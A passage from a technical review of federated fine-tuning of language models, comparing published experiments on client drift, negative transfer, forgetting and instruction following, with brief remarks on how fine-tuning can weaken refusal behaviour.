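If a client does train on refusals, for example with DPO, refusals become part of the loss and the theory of drift applies to them. In the two-client example, many local steps shift influence from the client with the steeper loss to the client with the flatter one, compared with minimizing the joint loss. Refusal training could therefore gain or lose influence, depending on how steep its loss is compared with the other clients' losses. The theorems take that steepness as given.

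## Experiments with mismatched domains: task accuracy and negative transfer

Client drift can move a joint model away from its optimum, but an institution that is deciding whether to join needs to know what this does to its accuracy. An early and unusually clear test is the four-client experiment that Ye and colleagues ran in 2024 with Llama2-7B, now an old and weak model. The joint model and the four local ones scored as follows:

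| Model | Conversation (MT-Bench, first turn) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Finance (FPB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General client alone | 4.29 | 0.061 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Mathematics client alone | 4.21 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.420 |
| Code client alone | 4.10 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0.511 |
| Finance client alone | 2.21 | 0.055 | 0.122 | 0.834 |
| Joint model | 4.60 | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.805 |

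The task in the Financial PhraseBank (FPB) is to label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The finance column gives the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

The joint model never ranked below second, so it had the best average rank. But it scored lower than the specialist in mathematics, code and finance, which is negative transfer for those three clients. The evidence is weakest for code, where the gap is only five of HumanEval's 164 problems. In mathematics, the specialist solved about 55 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance.

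Whether the finance client was better off joining depends on what it wants the model for. The joint model was 0.029 worse than the client's own model at sentiment classification but far better as an assistant, scoring 4.60 in conversation against 2.21. The client's own model had probably learned from its very short training answers to reply to everything in a word or two.

Ye and colleagues did not train a model on the four datasets pooled together, so the experiment cannot show whether the three clients lost accuracy because the server averaged separately trained copies, or because any single model trained on all four subjects would have lost it. A simpler explanation is that the joint model may have had too little mathematical training, in which case more rounds would have helped. With equal amounts of data, the mathematics client's changes count for a quarter of each average, and the other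 three clients contribute little mathematical training.

### Partners with the same kind of data

Joining a federation improves accuracy more reliably when the partners work on the same task. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues randomly split 10,000 financial sentiment examples among 50 clients, about 200 each. A client training alone scored 0.760 on FPB, while the joint model scored 0.850. The finance client in the four-domain test had 5,000 examples and reached 0.834 by itself. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the results suggest that the main benefit of a federation is more examples of the relevant task, and that a bank that already has thousands of them has little left to gain, even from other banks.

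The best recent comparison with pooled training is the benchmark that Sherpa.ai published in May 2026, *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*. It covers nine models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three ways of fine-tuning them: LoRA, QLoRA (LoRA on a compressed copy of the model) and IA3, which only rescales some of the model's internal signals. MedQA and MedMCQA contain medical examination questions, while FPB and FiQA-SA test financial sentiment. Five simulated institutions share each dataset. Averaging the published accuracies over all models and methods gives these differences, in percentage points:

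| Dataset | Joint model minus single-institution mean | Joint model minus pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | +8.1 | −0.9 |
| MedMCQA | +15.4 | −1.8 |
| FPB | +18.4 | −1.6 |
| FiQA-SA | +16.3 | +0.8 |

The joint model beat the single-institution mean in all 96 comparisons and matched or beat the pooled model in 29 of them. Its largest shortfall against the pooled model was 11.9 points, with the medical model FineMedLM-o1 using LoRA on MedMCQA. Sherpa.ai used only one random seed, so a gap of a point or two in any one comparison is weak evidence of a real difference. The averages are more reliable, and they show that federation with moderately uneven labels reduces accuracy on closed questions very little.

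These experiments are less informative about negative transfer. Each dataset has its own federation, so institutions from different domains, such as a hospital and a bank, never train together. Every model also takes the same full test, whatever mix of labels its institution holds. An institution whose sentences are mostly positive will learn to answer "positive" too often, which lowers its accuracy on the common test but might not on a test drawn from its own records. Part of the large gain over single institutions therefore reflects how unbalanced their labels were.

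*FlowerTune* (Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked 26 models on general knowledge, finance, medicine and coding. It too used a separate federation for each subject, with clients holding roughly equal shares of one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered most. Average accuracy in finance ranged from 37% to 84% among the 13 models that already had instruction tuning, whereas four averaging rules applied to Qwen2.5-7B gave between 65.4% and 68.3%. The gap between rules was widest in general knowledge, where accuracy ranged from 37.1% to 42.9%.

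These results do not show that averaging rules are unimportant for mismatched clients, because a corrective rule has little to correct when clients have similar data. Some of the scores are also poor measures of knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning scored 0.33% on MMLU, far below chance, probably because it did not answer in the expected form. Gao and colleagues included no local or pooled baselines, so their results do not show what a client gains by joining.

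### Eight tasks in one model

*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mixes tasks across clients. It is designed for a model owner who does not want to give clients the full model. The server removes 30% or 50% of the model's layers, clients fine-tune this smaller version with LoRA, and the server copies the trained layers back into the full model. In one setting, four clients share a single dataset. In the other, eight clients each hold a different dataset, of which four are sets of multiple-choice questions and four are language tasks such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another.

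The single-dataset federations produce a specialist for each task, so comparing the two settings shows what it costs to have one model for all eight. The figures are average accuracies over the eight tasks, in percent:

| Model and share of layers removed | Separate federation per task | One federation for eight tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 30% | 74.7 | 73.6 | −1.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 50% | 69.9 | 69.8 | −0.1 |
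| Mistral-7B, 30% | 78.3 | 76.9 | −1.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 50% | 75.7 | 76.1 | +0.4 |

Mismatch lowers accuracy only slightly in these runs, but they use a merging method that Fan and colleagues designed for conflicting clients. For each parameter, the server adds up the positive and negative changes separately, then averages only the changes on whichever side has the larger total, so that opposing changes don't cancel out. With half the layers removed, plain FedAvg on the eight tasks scored 68.1% for LLaMA2 and 74.4% for Mistral, both 1.7 points below the new method. FedProx's penalty on distance made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues did not try plain averaging on the separate federations, so how much mismatch lowers accuracy under FedAvg remains unknown.

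The comparison with pooled training is also hard to interpret. The full LLaMA2 model reached 77.2% when trained on pooled data, so the gap to 69.8% includes the accuracy lost by training a version with half its layers missing. The same pooled scores appear for both settings, although the first calls for a baseline trained on one dataset at a time and the second for one trained on all eight together.

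Accuracy on individual tasks changed more than the averages did. On MNLI, one of the language tasks, accuracy was 1.8 to 5.4 points lower in the mixed federation in all four comparisons. On two of the question sets, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, it was higher in all four, by up to 2.2 points. MNLI has by far the most training examples of the eight tasks, so its client had the least to gain from the others. Fan and colleagues did not test a model that one client had trained alone, but the pattern matches the four-domain experiment, where clients with plenty of their own data lost accuracy on their own task.

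### Where uneven data look costly

The largest reported losses come from a different kind of mismatch, in which all clients do the same task but hold different shares of the labels. Zhou and Shang fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text classifier with 125 million parameters, on QQP, a set of question pairs that either do or do not mean the same thing. Accuracy fell steeply as alpha fell and the labels became more uneven:

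| Alpha | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA factors averaged separately | 82.2% | 77.3% | 65.2% | 64.1% | 63.2% |
| ILoRA | 83.2% | 79.8% | 74.5% | 71.1% | 68.2% |

The 19-point drop is a real failure, but it probably comes from the classifier collapsing to a single answer rather than from the gradual loss of skill that the table seems to show. The last figure for separate averaging, 63.18% before rounding, is also the share of QQP's standard validation pairs that are not duplicates, so a model would get that score by answering "not a duplicate" every time. Exactly the same number appears in two other QQP experiments in the paper, one with three clients and one with fifteen.

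The trend also fails at the most skewed setting. In a separate test with alpha at 0.1, a variant of separate averaging scored 85.4% on QQP, better than at any milder setting in the table. With three clients, two labels and such a low alpha, a random split can easily leave one client with most of the data, which makes training resemble ordinary centralized training. Zhou and Shang used a fixed seed, so one lucky or unlucky split could decide a result. On AGNews, which sorts news stories into four topics, separate averaging scored 91.6% at an alpha of 0.5 and 91.2% at 0.6, so the loss on QQP is not typical even of this one small model.

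Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Data-Driven Heterogeneous Model Architectures*, studied several kinds of mismatch with one language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They used ten clients and 200 local steps per round, and tested each client on its own domain or task. They compared three methods: plain federated LoRA, federated LoRA that each client fine-tunes further on its own data, and their own method, FedAMoLE, which gives every client a different set of LoRA modules. The scores are accuracies, except on free-text tasks, where they are ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer.

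| Data and split | One joint model | Joint model, then local fine-tuning | FedAMoLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench, one domain per client | 43.8 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Hybrid, one task per client | 59.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| Natural Instructions, one task per client | 54.1 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| SNLI, alpha 1.0 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| Dolly-15K, alpha 0.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Dolly-15K, alpha 1.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 29.7 |
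| Dolly-15K, alpha 100 | 27.3 | 27.2 | 28.3 |

On Dolly-15K, a collection of everyday instructions, uneven data did no visible harm. The joint model scored slightly higher on the most uneven split than on the nearly even one, but the difference is within the variation between random seeds. FedAMoLE gained about one point at every alpha, including on the nearly even split, so the gain cannot come from repairing a mismatch. The method's extra modules may account for it.

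Results on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, seem to point the other way. Local fine-tuning raised the score by 3.6 points and FedAMoLE by 5.7. However, the comparison has no even split for SNLI, so the harm from uneven data has to be inferred from the gains from personalisation, which can be misleading. If 70% of a client's pairs carry one label and its test has the same mix, a personalised model can gain several points just by choosing that label in doubtful cases. The joint model cannot do this for ten clients at once, so it could score lower without being worse at the task itself.

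### Testing the explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether clients harm each other more as their tasks grow further apart. FedAMoLE's largest gain over a single joint model, 8.7 points, came on BigBench, where every client had a different domain. But in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the distance between tasks predicted harm poorly. With LLaMA2 and 30% of the layers removed, MNLI and RTE lost 5.4 points each when all eight tasks shared a model, more than any other task. The two are closely related, since both ask whether one sentence follows from another, but MNLI has three possible answers and RTE has two.

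The number of local steps matters in theory, but none of these experiments varied it alone. Sherpa.ai's benchmark allows an indirect comparison because each institution makes one pass over its data per round. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions and FPB has 4,840 sentences, so institutions training on MedMCQA took many times more steps between averages than those training on FPB. But the two fell short of pooling by similar amounts, 1.8 points on MedMCQA and 1.6 on FPB. Ye and colleagues' standard setting is only ten steps per round, and their specialists still beat the joint model. Long local training may well do harm in harder cases, but it does not explain these results.

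Pretraining is the third candidate. Wang and colleagues argued that large pretrained models need to change so little during fine-tuning that averaging barely affects them. The small losses in most language-model experiments fit that view. But RoBERTa is pretrained too, so pretraining alone is not enough protection. Model size seems to matter little within the range that institutions are likely to use. Averaged over Sherpa.ai's four datasets, the joint version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.9 points below its pooled version, and the joint version of Qwen3 with 8 billion scored 1.1 points below its own.

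The way a model gives its answer may matter more. A classifier such as RoBERTa usually needs a new output layer, trained from scratch. If nearly all of a client's examples have one label, that layer can quickly learn to always give that label. Sherpa.ai's models answered with a letter, which they could already do.

Federation also helped less when the starting model was already specialised in the task's domain. With LoRA on MedQA, Qwen3-8B rose from 55.4% for an average institution training alone to 68.3% in the federation, a gain of 12.9 points. II-Medical-8B, which was already specialised in medicine, rose from 65.9% to 71.4%, a gain of 5.5 points. A hospital that can download a good medical model may therefore gain less than half as much from federation as it would with a general model.

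Another possible explanation for several of these results is that clients conflict when the prompt does not show which client the model should imitate. A request to summarise a text looks different from a request for ideas, so one model can learn both from different clients, as on Dolly-15K. But question pairs from a client with mostly duplicates look much like pairs from a client with hardly any. The only systematic difference is how often each answer is right, and local training pushes each copy of the model toward the most common answer in its client's data. This explanation is an inference from experiments that were not designed to test it. It also does not account for the four-domain result, where three specialists still did better even though the prompts were easy to tell apart. Too little training on each subject is a more likely cause there.

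### Grouping similar clients

If unrelated partners cause the harm, an obvious remedy is to have each client train mainly with similar clients. Ye and colleagues suggest forming groups when clients' values conflict, and the same idea applies to subject matter. Hospitals would share one model and banks another. Each group would keep the relevant examples and exclude model updates from unrelated domains.

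Grouping needs several similar clients. In the four-domain experiment, every group would have had one member, leaving four local models. The mathematics, code and finance clients would have recovered their specialist scores, but the general client's conversation score would have fallen back from 4.60 to 4.29, and the finance client's from 4.60 to 2.21.

Zhang and colleagues use a softer form of grouping in FedAMoLE. All clients share one LoRA module, and the server keeps a pool of others. In each round, clients send numerical summaries of their data and of the modules they trained. The server then assigns each module in the pool to the clients whose data fit it best, with a minimum and maximum number of modules per client. Clients with similar data thus train some modules together without belonging to a single group.

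The ablations only partly support the idea that the gains come from careful matching. On Natural Instructions, the full method scored 61.3 and a fixed manual assignment of modules scored 60.8, while randomly reassigning them every round scored 52.9, slightly below ordinary local fine-tuning at 53.5. Keeping modules with the same clients therefore helped far more than choosing the best clients for them. On SNLI, however, random reassignment (88.1) beat the fixed assignment (87.2). Removing the shared module lowered the Natural Instructions score by 5.3 points, so sharing a module helped even clients with different tasks.

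The method uses more bandwidth and training time than plain LoRA, though the overhead is still modest. With 30 modules in the pool, a client's upload rose from 1.6 to 12.5 megabytes per round and its training time from about 5 to 16 seconds, with almost no extra memory. The server can also learn something about each client's data from the summaries, so Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to them for privacy.

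Merging rules can implicitly group clients. In FedProxy, the server keeps less of an update if it differs from the others, and gives more weight to clients whose updates are strongly related to the rest. This may well raise average accuracy, but it could also leave a lone hospital among seven banks with little influence on the model it helped train, and the average would hardly reflect this.

### Keeping part of the model local

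The other main remedy is to train a joint model but let each client adjust it. The method that takes the fewest resources is to fine-tune the finished model on the client's own data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this added 3.8 points on BigBench and 3.6 on SNLI, but only 0.9 on Hybrid, and lowered the score on Natural Instructions by 0.8. A client can try it without anyone else's agreement and discard the result if it doesn't help.

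FDLoRA, which Zhang and colleagues included for comparison, trains a shared and a private LoRA module for each client and then searches for the best way to combine them. It was the strongest existing method on the three datasets with a different domain or task for each client, scoring 48.2 on BigBench, 60.3 on Hybrid and 57.0 on Natural Instructions. On Dolly-15K it did slightly worse than the plain joint model at all three values of alpha. Private parameters are therefore most useful when clients need different behavior, since otherwise they split the training between more parameters for no benefit.

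Zhang and colleagues compared all these methods with one another but not with models that clients trained alone. FedAMoLE's average lead of 2.9 points over the next best method shows that it is a better way to federate on these data, but not that most clients would have done worse by training alone.

Personalisation can also undo the gains from federation. These tests score each client only on its own kind of data, so a model moved closer to that data is bound to look good. In the four-domain experiment, the model closest to the finance client's data was the best at sentiment and by far the worst at conversation. A bank that personalises the joint model should therefore test it on both tasks. If no single version does well enough, the bank could use its own model for classification and the joint one as an assistant. With LoRA, running both adds little overhead, because they can share the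 same frozen base model and differ only in a small file.

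## Experiments on forgetting, across clients and over time

The accuracy experiments compared finished models with each other, but measuring forgetting requires scoring the same model before and after training.

### Forgetting as a number

The simplest measure is the score before training minus the score after it:

$$F = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

A positive $F$ means the model got worse. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical data, without federation, lowered a model's average over three general tests from 86.1 to 81.3, so $F$ is 4.8 points. The tests were MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a test of Chinese pronouns, so the average doesn't show whether the model lost knowledge, instruction following or both. Because such a loss can occur without federation, a consortium can't attribute a similar one to federation without a local baseline.

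Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning*, use a measure for models that learn several tasks in turn. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, average forgetting is

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(A_{j,j} - A_{T,j}\big)$$

Backward transfer is average forgetting with the sign reversed. Suppose some hospitals train a model on discharge letters, then on referral letters, then on billing questions. Accuracy on discharge letters is 80% right after that stage and 62% at the end, while accuracy on referral letters goes from 75% to 69%. The model has forgotten 18 and 6 points, or 12 on average. The average leaves out billing questions because no training followed them. A low forgetting score means little without the final accuracy, because a model that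 only reached 60% on discharge letters and ended at 58% would have forgotten just 2 points there but still be less accurate than this one.

Researchers use "forgetting" for three kinds of loss. A joint model can lose general abilities that the base model had before any client trained it. It can lose ability in one client's domain because of other clients' updates, even if nobody's data change. It can also lose ability on older tasks as the clients' data change over time and they stop training on those tasks.

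Forgetting need not affect every ability equally. A model could lose 5 points on MMLU and still refuse 95% of harmful requests, so a drop in task accuracy is not evidence that a model has become less safe. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a model could start answering harmful requests while keeping its MMLU score.

### The base model's general abilities

Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Adaptive Transformer Block Expansion in Federated Fine-Tuning*, report that federation increases the loss of general abilities. They fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-base on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, once with pooled data and once with ten clients. Pooled training lowered accuracy on three other language tasks by about 4.5% to 12%. Federated training with alpha at 0.1 lowered it by 13% to 31%, and more even splits lowered it less. The paper's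 introduction gives different ranges, 11–14% for pooled training and 17–27% for federated training.

The design has both a pooled baseline and several degrees of mismatch, which is rare. However, the reference score comes from a separate copy of RoBERTa that was fine-tuned directly on each test task, so the drop may include skill that the MRPC model never had. The effect of alpha also may not extend to instruction tuning. In *Optimizing Cross-Client Domain Coverage for Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) trained on medical, financial and mathematical instructions with alpha from 0.01 to 10. They found no consistent relation between uneven data and scores in the domain, but they did not measure forgetting.

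The remedy that Huo and colleagues propose, FedBE, adds new transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the model, and trains only those. If $x_l$ is the signal entering block $l$ and $\phi_l$ is the original block, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \phi_l(x_l) + \phi_{\text{new}}\big(\phi_l(x_l)\big)$$

As with LoRA, the added term starts at zero. The server chooses where to add new blocks by training briefly on its own small dataset and looking for the blocks with the largest gradients, with a bonus for spreading the additions out. Clients with an even mix of labels train the new blocks near the input, and clients with a skewed mix train those near the output.

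A model can forget even when its original weights are frozen, as they are both in LoRA and when new blocks are added, because the added parameters can change any answer. In the MRPC experiment, adding three blocks to RoBERTa's twelve reduced the drop from 13.7% to 4.8% on RTE, from 20.8% to 8.0% on QNLI and from 25.5% to 11.0% on SST-2.

The paper's main claim is that FedBE achieves "12–74% higher accuracy retention on general tasks" than existing federated methods. The tasks are six from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests: MRPC, RTE, QNLI, SST-2, QQP and CoLA. The baselines are full fine-tuning (FedNLP), small trainable layers inserted into the model (FedAdapter) and LoRA (FedLoRA). Huo and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the range, and it doesn't match the published scores as either percentage points or relative gains. The largest gap is 33 points, between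 87.2% and 54.4% on SST-2, which is a relative gain of 60%. The smallest relative gain is below 1%. Elsewhere the paper mixes percentage points and relative percentages.

Subtracting each method's scores from those of the original model gives the average forgetting over the six tasks, in percentage points:

| Starting model | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | FedBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | −4.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −8.9 |
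| BERT-large | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | −2.6 |

FedBE has the best forgetting scores, but they are negative, which means that the models improved. The models also had little to forget. The original RoBERTa scored 52.9% on QNLI and 54.0% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%. More than half of FedBE's improvement on RoBERTa comes from SST-2, which consists of film reviews sorted by sentiment, as does IMDB, one of the paper's two main training sets. The results suggest that FedBE helps a small classifier carry skills over to related tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether it would preserve a capable assistant's knowledge. The paper does not test instruction following or refusals.

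Ren and colleagues change the training data instead. Before federated training, each client has the starting model rewrite every reference answer in the model's own style, with the original answer in view. *RAFT* (2026) justifies such rewriting for a single trainer because answers far from a model's usual way of writing force abrupt parameter changes, which overwrite earlier knowledge. In a federation, rewriting also replaces several clients' styles with one. Across five domains, it raised the cosine similarity between gradients from different clients' data by 8 to 42 percentage points.

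Rewriting also damages the answers. About 47% of the rewritten answers no longer fully entailed the original, and the rewrites were longer and contained twice as many filler words. One original answer correctly named Sergio Agüero as the scorer of a winning goal, but the rewrite falsely added that he had come on as a substitute with 90 seconds left.

FedSDR's rectification step is meant to keep such errors and padding out of the joint model. Each client trains a smoothing LoRA module on the rewritten answers and freezes it, then trains a rectifying LoRA module on the original answers with both modules active. The client sends only the rectifying module to the server.

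With Llama-2-7B and eight clients, MMLU accuracy was 45.2% for FedAvg, 47.0% for self-distillation alone and 47.1% for FedSDR, so rectification added almost nothing on this test. FedAvg scored 40.7% on MMLU in another of the paper's comparisons, and the 4.5-point gap between its two scores is larger than any gap between the three methods. The gains were larger with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and five domains. FedSDR scored 78.3% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval, compared with 66.8% and 52.4% for FedAvg. Qwen could already do mathematics and write code, so FedSDR may have prevented forgetting rather than improved learning. But the paper has no scores from before training, so the amount of forgetting is unknown.

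Ren and colleagues did not test refusals. In one experiment, a judge model rated instruction following as one of seven criteria, but they report only a combined score. The judge's prompt also included the hypothesis that distilled data would help, which could have biased the ratings.

### One client's domain

A joint model can gain skill in a client's domain in one round and lose it in the next. Average accuracy may hide this. Ojewale, Chis and colleagues (2026), in *FlashbackCL*, describe an earlier measure that counts only the drops between rounds:

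$$F_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \max\big(0,\; A_{t-1}^c - A_t^c\big)$$

Here $A_t^c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ after round $t$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The same formula works for domains. If accuracy rises by 6 points in mathematics, stays level in finance and falls by 6 points in medicine, the average doesn't change, but $F_t$ is 2.

Xu, Shu and colleagues (2024) raised this problem early for instruction tuning, in *DoFIT*. They argued that existing methods dealt with differences between clients but ignored differences between domains, so when a client with scarce data drew on a related domain, the joint model could lose information about the client's own domain. DoFIT tries to reduce this interference by treating the weights that matter to several domains separately from the rest when it combines domains. When training resumes on a domain, the starting weights also include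 information from the other domains, placed where it conflicts least with what has already been learned from that domain.

Xu and colleagues report less forgetting than with conventional federated instruction tuning on several datasets. Their claim concerns performance in the clients' domains, not refusals. It also covers models that perform below their potential in a domain, which is closer to negative transfer than to forgetting unless the joint model once did better there. The four-domain experiment by Ye and colleagues is similarly ambiguous because it does not show whether the joint model was better at mathematics in an earlier round.

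### Older tasks as data drift

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Continual Instruction Tuning*, built a benchmark in which the clients' tasks change. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text, and the tasks include reading charts, solving visual arithmetic problems and writing captions. There are 50 clients, of which five take part in each round, and every stage lasts ten rounds. In one setting all clients learn the same task at each stage. In the other, different clients can learn different tasks in the same stage. The average accuracy on eight tasks after the last stage, in percent, was as follows, with moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet setting of 1.0):

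| Training | Same task at each stage | Different tasks at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Plain federated fine-tuning | 47.2 | 58.0 |
| DISCO | 56.2 | 63.3 |
| All tasks pooled | 66.6 | 66.6 |

Plain fine-tuning ended almost 11 points higher when clients worked on different tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if mismatch caused forgetting. A likely explanation is that each client's training helps the joint model retain tasks that other clients are not currently training on. Some tasks also return in later stages of that setting, so the two columns differ in more than the mismatch between clients.

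In the same-task setting, making the data more uneven (by lowering the parameter from 5.0 to 0.5) reduced the final accuracy of plain fine-tuning only from 48.0% to 46.2%. The gap between plain fine-tuning and pooled training is ten times as large as this drop, which suggests that the main problem is learning the tasks one after another. Low final accuracy could reflect either forgetting or a failure to learn, but accuracy on the first task fell as training on later tasks continued, which suggests forgetting.

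DISCO, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, keeps a separate LoRA module for each task, so training on a new task doesn't overwrite an old one. Each client sends the average of its instructions' embeddings (numerical summaries of their text), and the server uses this to match the client's update to a module. When a user asks a question, the model compares it with the stored averages and weights the modules by

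$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/0.05}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.05}}$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity to task $i$. With two modules and similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. This selection matters: with every module fully active, accuracy in the same-task setting fell from 56.2% to 51.7%. Since the weights always add up to 1, a harmful request would also activate some task's module, and the benchmark does not test what the model would then do. Despite its name, it doesn't test instruction following separately either. It scores short answers against a reference and captions by their overlap with reference captions.

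Liu and colleagues measured forgetting directly, in a model that classifies social-media posts with images. Ten clients trained MiniCPM-V-2.6 on three successive groups of events, from the rumor dataset PHEME or the disaster dataset CrisisMMD. Average forgetting in percentage points was:

| Method | PHEME, alpha 0.5 | PHEME, alpha 0.1 | CrisisMMD, alpha 0.5 | CrisisMMD, alpha 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
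| FedAvg | 22.7 | 27.9 | 24.9 | 31.2 |
| FedProx | 20.9 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 28.1 |
| FedCMM | 8.7 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 12.8 |

The more uneven split added 5 to 6 points to FedAvg's forgetting, so mismatch between clients can make drift over time more harmful. The experiments did not include an even split, so it is unclear how much of the 23 to 25 points of forgetting under the less uneven split also came from mismatch. FedProx helped little, as one would expect from a penalty whose reference point moves every round.

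Liu and colleagues' method, FedCMM, combines three protections against forgetting. Each client trains a small generator that produces artificial examples of past events, as embeddings rather than posts. A penalty discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier events, and is calculated separately for the image, language and connecting parts of the model. The server also discards updates that point in a very different direction from the average. On PHEME, forgetting rose from 8.7 points to 13.6 without the artificial examples, to 10.9 without the penalty and to 9.5 without the server's filter. The filter contributes least, and like FedProxy's merging rule, it could leave a lone hospital among banks with little or no influence on the model.

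In the same experiments, when 30% of clients lagged one task behind, FedAvg's accuracy on PHEME fell from 73.8% to 65.7% and FedCMM's from 86.3% to 82.4%. Training for four local passes per round instead of one lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 2.6 points on PHEME and 10.8 on CrisisMMD, which supports the theory that longer local training increases drift. All these experiments measured only classification accuracy, not instruction following or refusals.

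### Separating time from clients

Ojewale and colleagues divide the data mismatch into two parts, the difference between clients and the change over time. Suppose emergency cases make up 70% of one hospital's records in March, 40% of all clients' records in March and 30% of all clients' records over the whole year. The hospital's March figure is 40 percentage points above the yearly average. Of these, 30 come from the difference between clients (70% versus 40%) and 10 from the change over time (40% versus 30%).

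To measure forgetting over time, they keep a fixed test set for each phase of training and compare the joint model's accuracy at the end of that phase with its accuracy after later phases. They state that differences between clients do not affect this measure. The test sets are fixed, but the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that uneven clients can still make the model forget more. Separating the effect of uneven clients from that of drifting data would take four runs: an even and an uneven split across clients, each with fixed and with drifting data.

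FlashbackCL extends Flashback, which counts how many examples of each class the clients have trained on. Flashback uses these counts to set how strongly training preserves what the model has learned about each class. The counts never fall, so classes that have disappeared from the clients' data keep their influence. FlashbackCL multiplies the counts by 0.97 every round, which leaves about 30% of an old count after 40 rounds. Each client also stores some old examples, balanced across classes, and mixes them into its training.

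In the main test, 50 clients classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the pair of classes in their data changed every 40 rounds. With abrupt changes, FlashbackCL lost 7.3 points to forgetting and finished at 56.6% accuracy. Flashback lost 12.6 points and finished at 51.9%, while FedAvg lost 17.9 and finished at 15.7%. When old classes returned in a cycle, FlashbackCL forgot slightly more than Flashback, though the difference was within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 with no drift, FedAvg had the highest accuracy, 30.8%, compared with 26.5% for FlashbackCL, so protection against forgetting can reduce accuracy when the data are stable.

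These results are weak evidence about language models. The network had about 580,000 parameters, its task involved no instructions to follow or requests to refuse, and Ojewale and colleagues do not claim that the gains transfer to fine-tuning large models. Class counts also have no obvious equivalent for free-text answers. The fixed test set for each phase is easy to adapt to language models, since an institution can keep old questions and ask them again after every update.

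Replaying old examples is the most promising remedy to carry over, because it was also the most useful part of FedCMM, which used a much larger model. A hospital that can legally keep its older records could mix some of them into each training round without sharing them. It could also mix in harmful requests paired with refusals, although none of these experiments tried that.

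## Experiments on instruction following, including real users' data

The experiments on forgetting mostly scored labels and short answers, but an assistant also has to handle requests with many acceptable answers. Ye and colleagues tested such requests in 2024, in an early study of federated instruction tuning. They divided 20,000 general instructions with GPT-4 answers at random among 20 clients. They then trained Llama2-7B for 200 rounds, with two clients taking part in each. The joint model scored 3.35 on MT-Bench and 45.1% on MMLU, compared with 2.84 and 38.7% for a model trained by one client alone.

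The split was random, so the clients' data did not differ systematically. The gain therefore reflects having twenty times as many examples, and is not evidence that instruction following holds up when clients' data differ. Most of the gain came from the first question of each conversation, where the score rose from 3.85 to 4.65. The score on the follow-up question rose only from 1.84 to 2.03.

The MMLU gap probably comes from forgetting in the lone client's model. The experiment has no score for the starting model, but in later tests other fine-tuned copies of Llama2-7B scored about 46%, close to the joint model. Ye and colleagues suggest that the joint model overfits less because the clients' combined data are more diverse.

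### Clients made from real people

In *FedLLM-Bench*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2024) divided public collections of instructions and conversations by the real people who contributed them, instead of at random. They dropped contributors with little data and gave each remaining contributor's records to a separate client.

| Dataset | One client is | Clients | Examples | Mean per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
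| Fed-Aya | an annotator who wrote at least 100 examples, in one of several languages | 38 | 25,513 | 671 |
| Fed-ChatbotIT | a user who compared chatbots' answers at least 10 times | 237 | 6,166 | 26 |
| Fed-WildChat | an internet address with at least 200 ChatGPT conversations | 100 | 52,703 | 527 |
| Fed-ChatbotPA | a user who gave at least 5 preferences between answers | 747 | 9,508 | 13 |

These clients differ in language, subject, length and quality at once, as institutions do. But they are individuals, and most have far less data than a hospital or bank would. In Fed-WildChat, ChatGPT also wrote all the answers, so the training answers reflect a common standard even though the clients' requests differ. This may make the clients easier to combine than institutions with their own house styles.

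When models were trained on whole conversations from Fed-WildChat, FedAvg with 50 of the 100 clients scored 3.99 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.27 for a client training alone. When they were trained on single exchanges, federation with all 100 clients raised the first-turn score from 4.15 to 4.81. On Fed-ChatbotIT, federation raised the first-turn score from 3.73 to 4.30, while the MMLU score stayed at about 46%.

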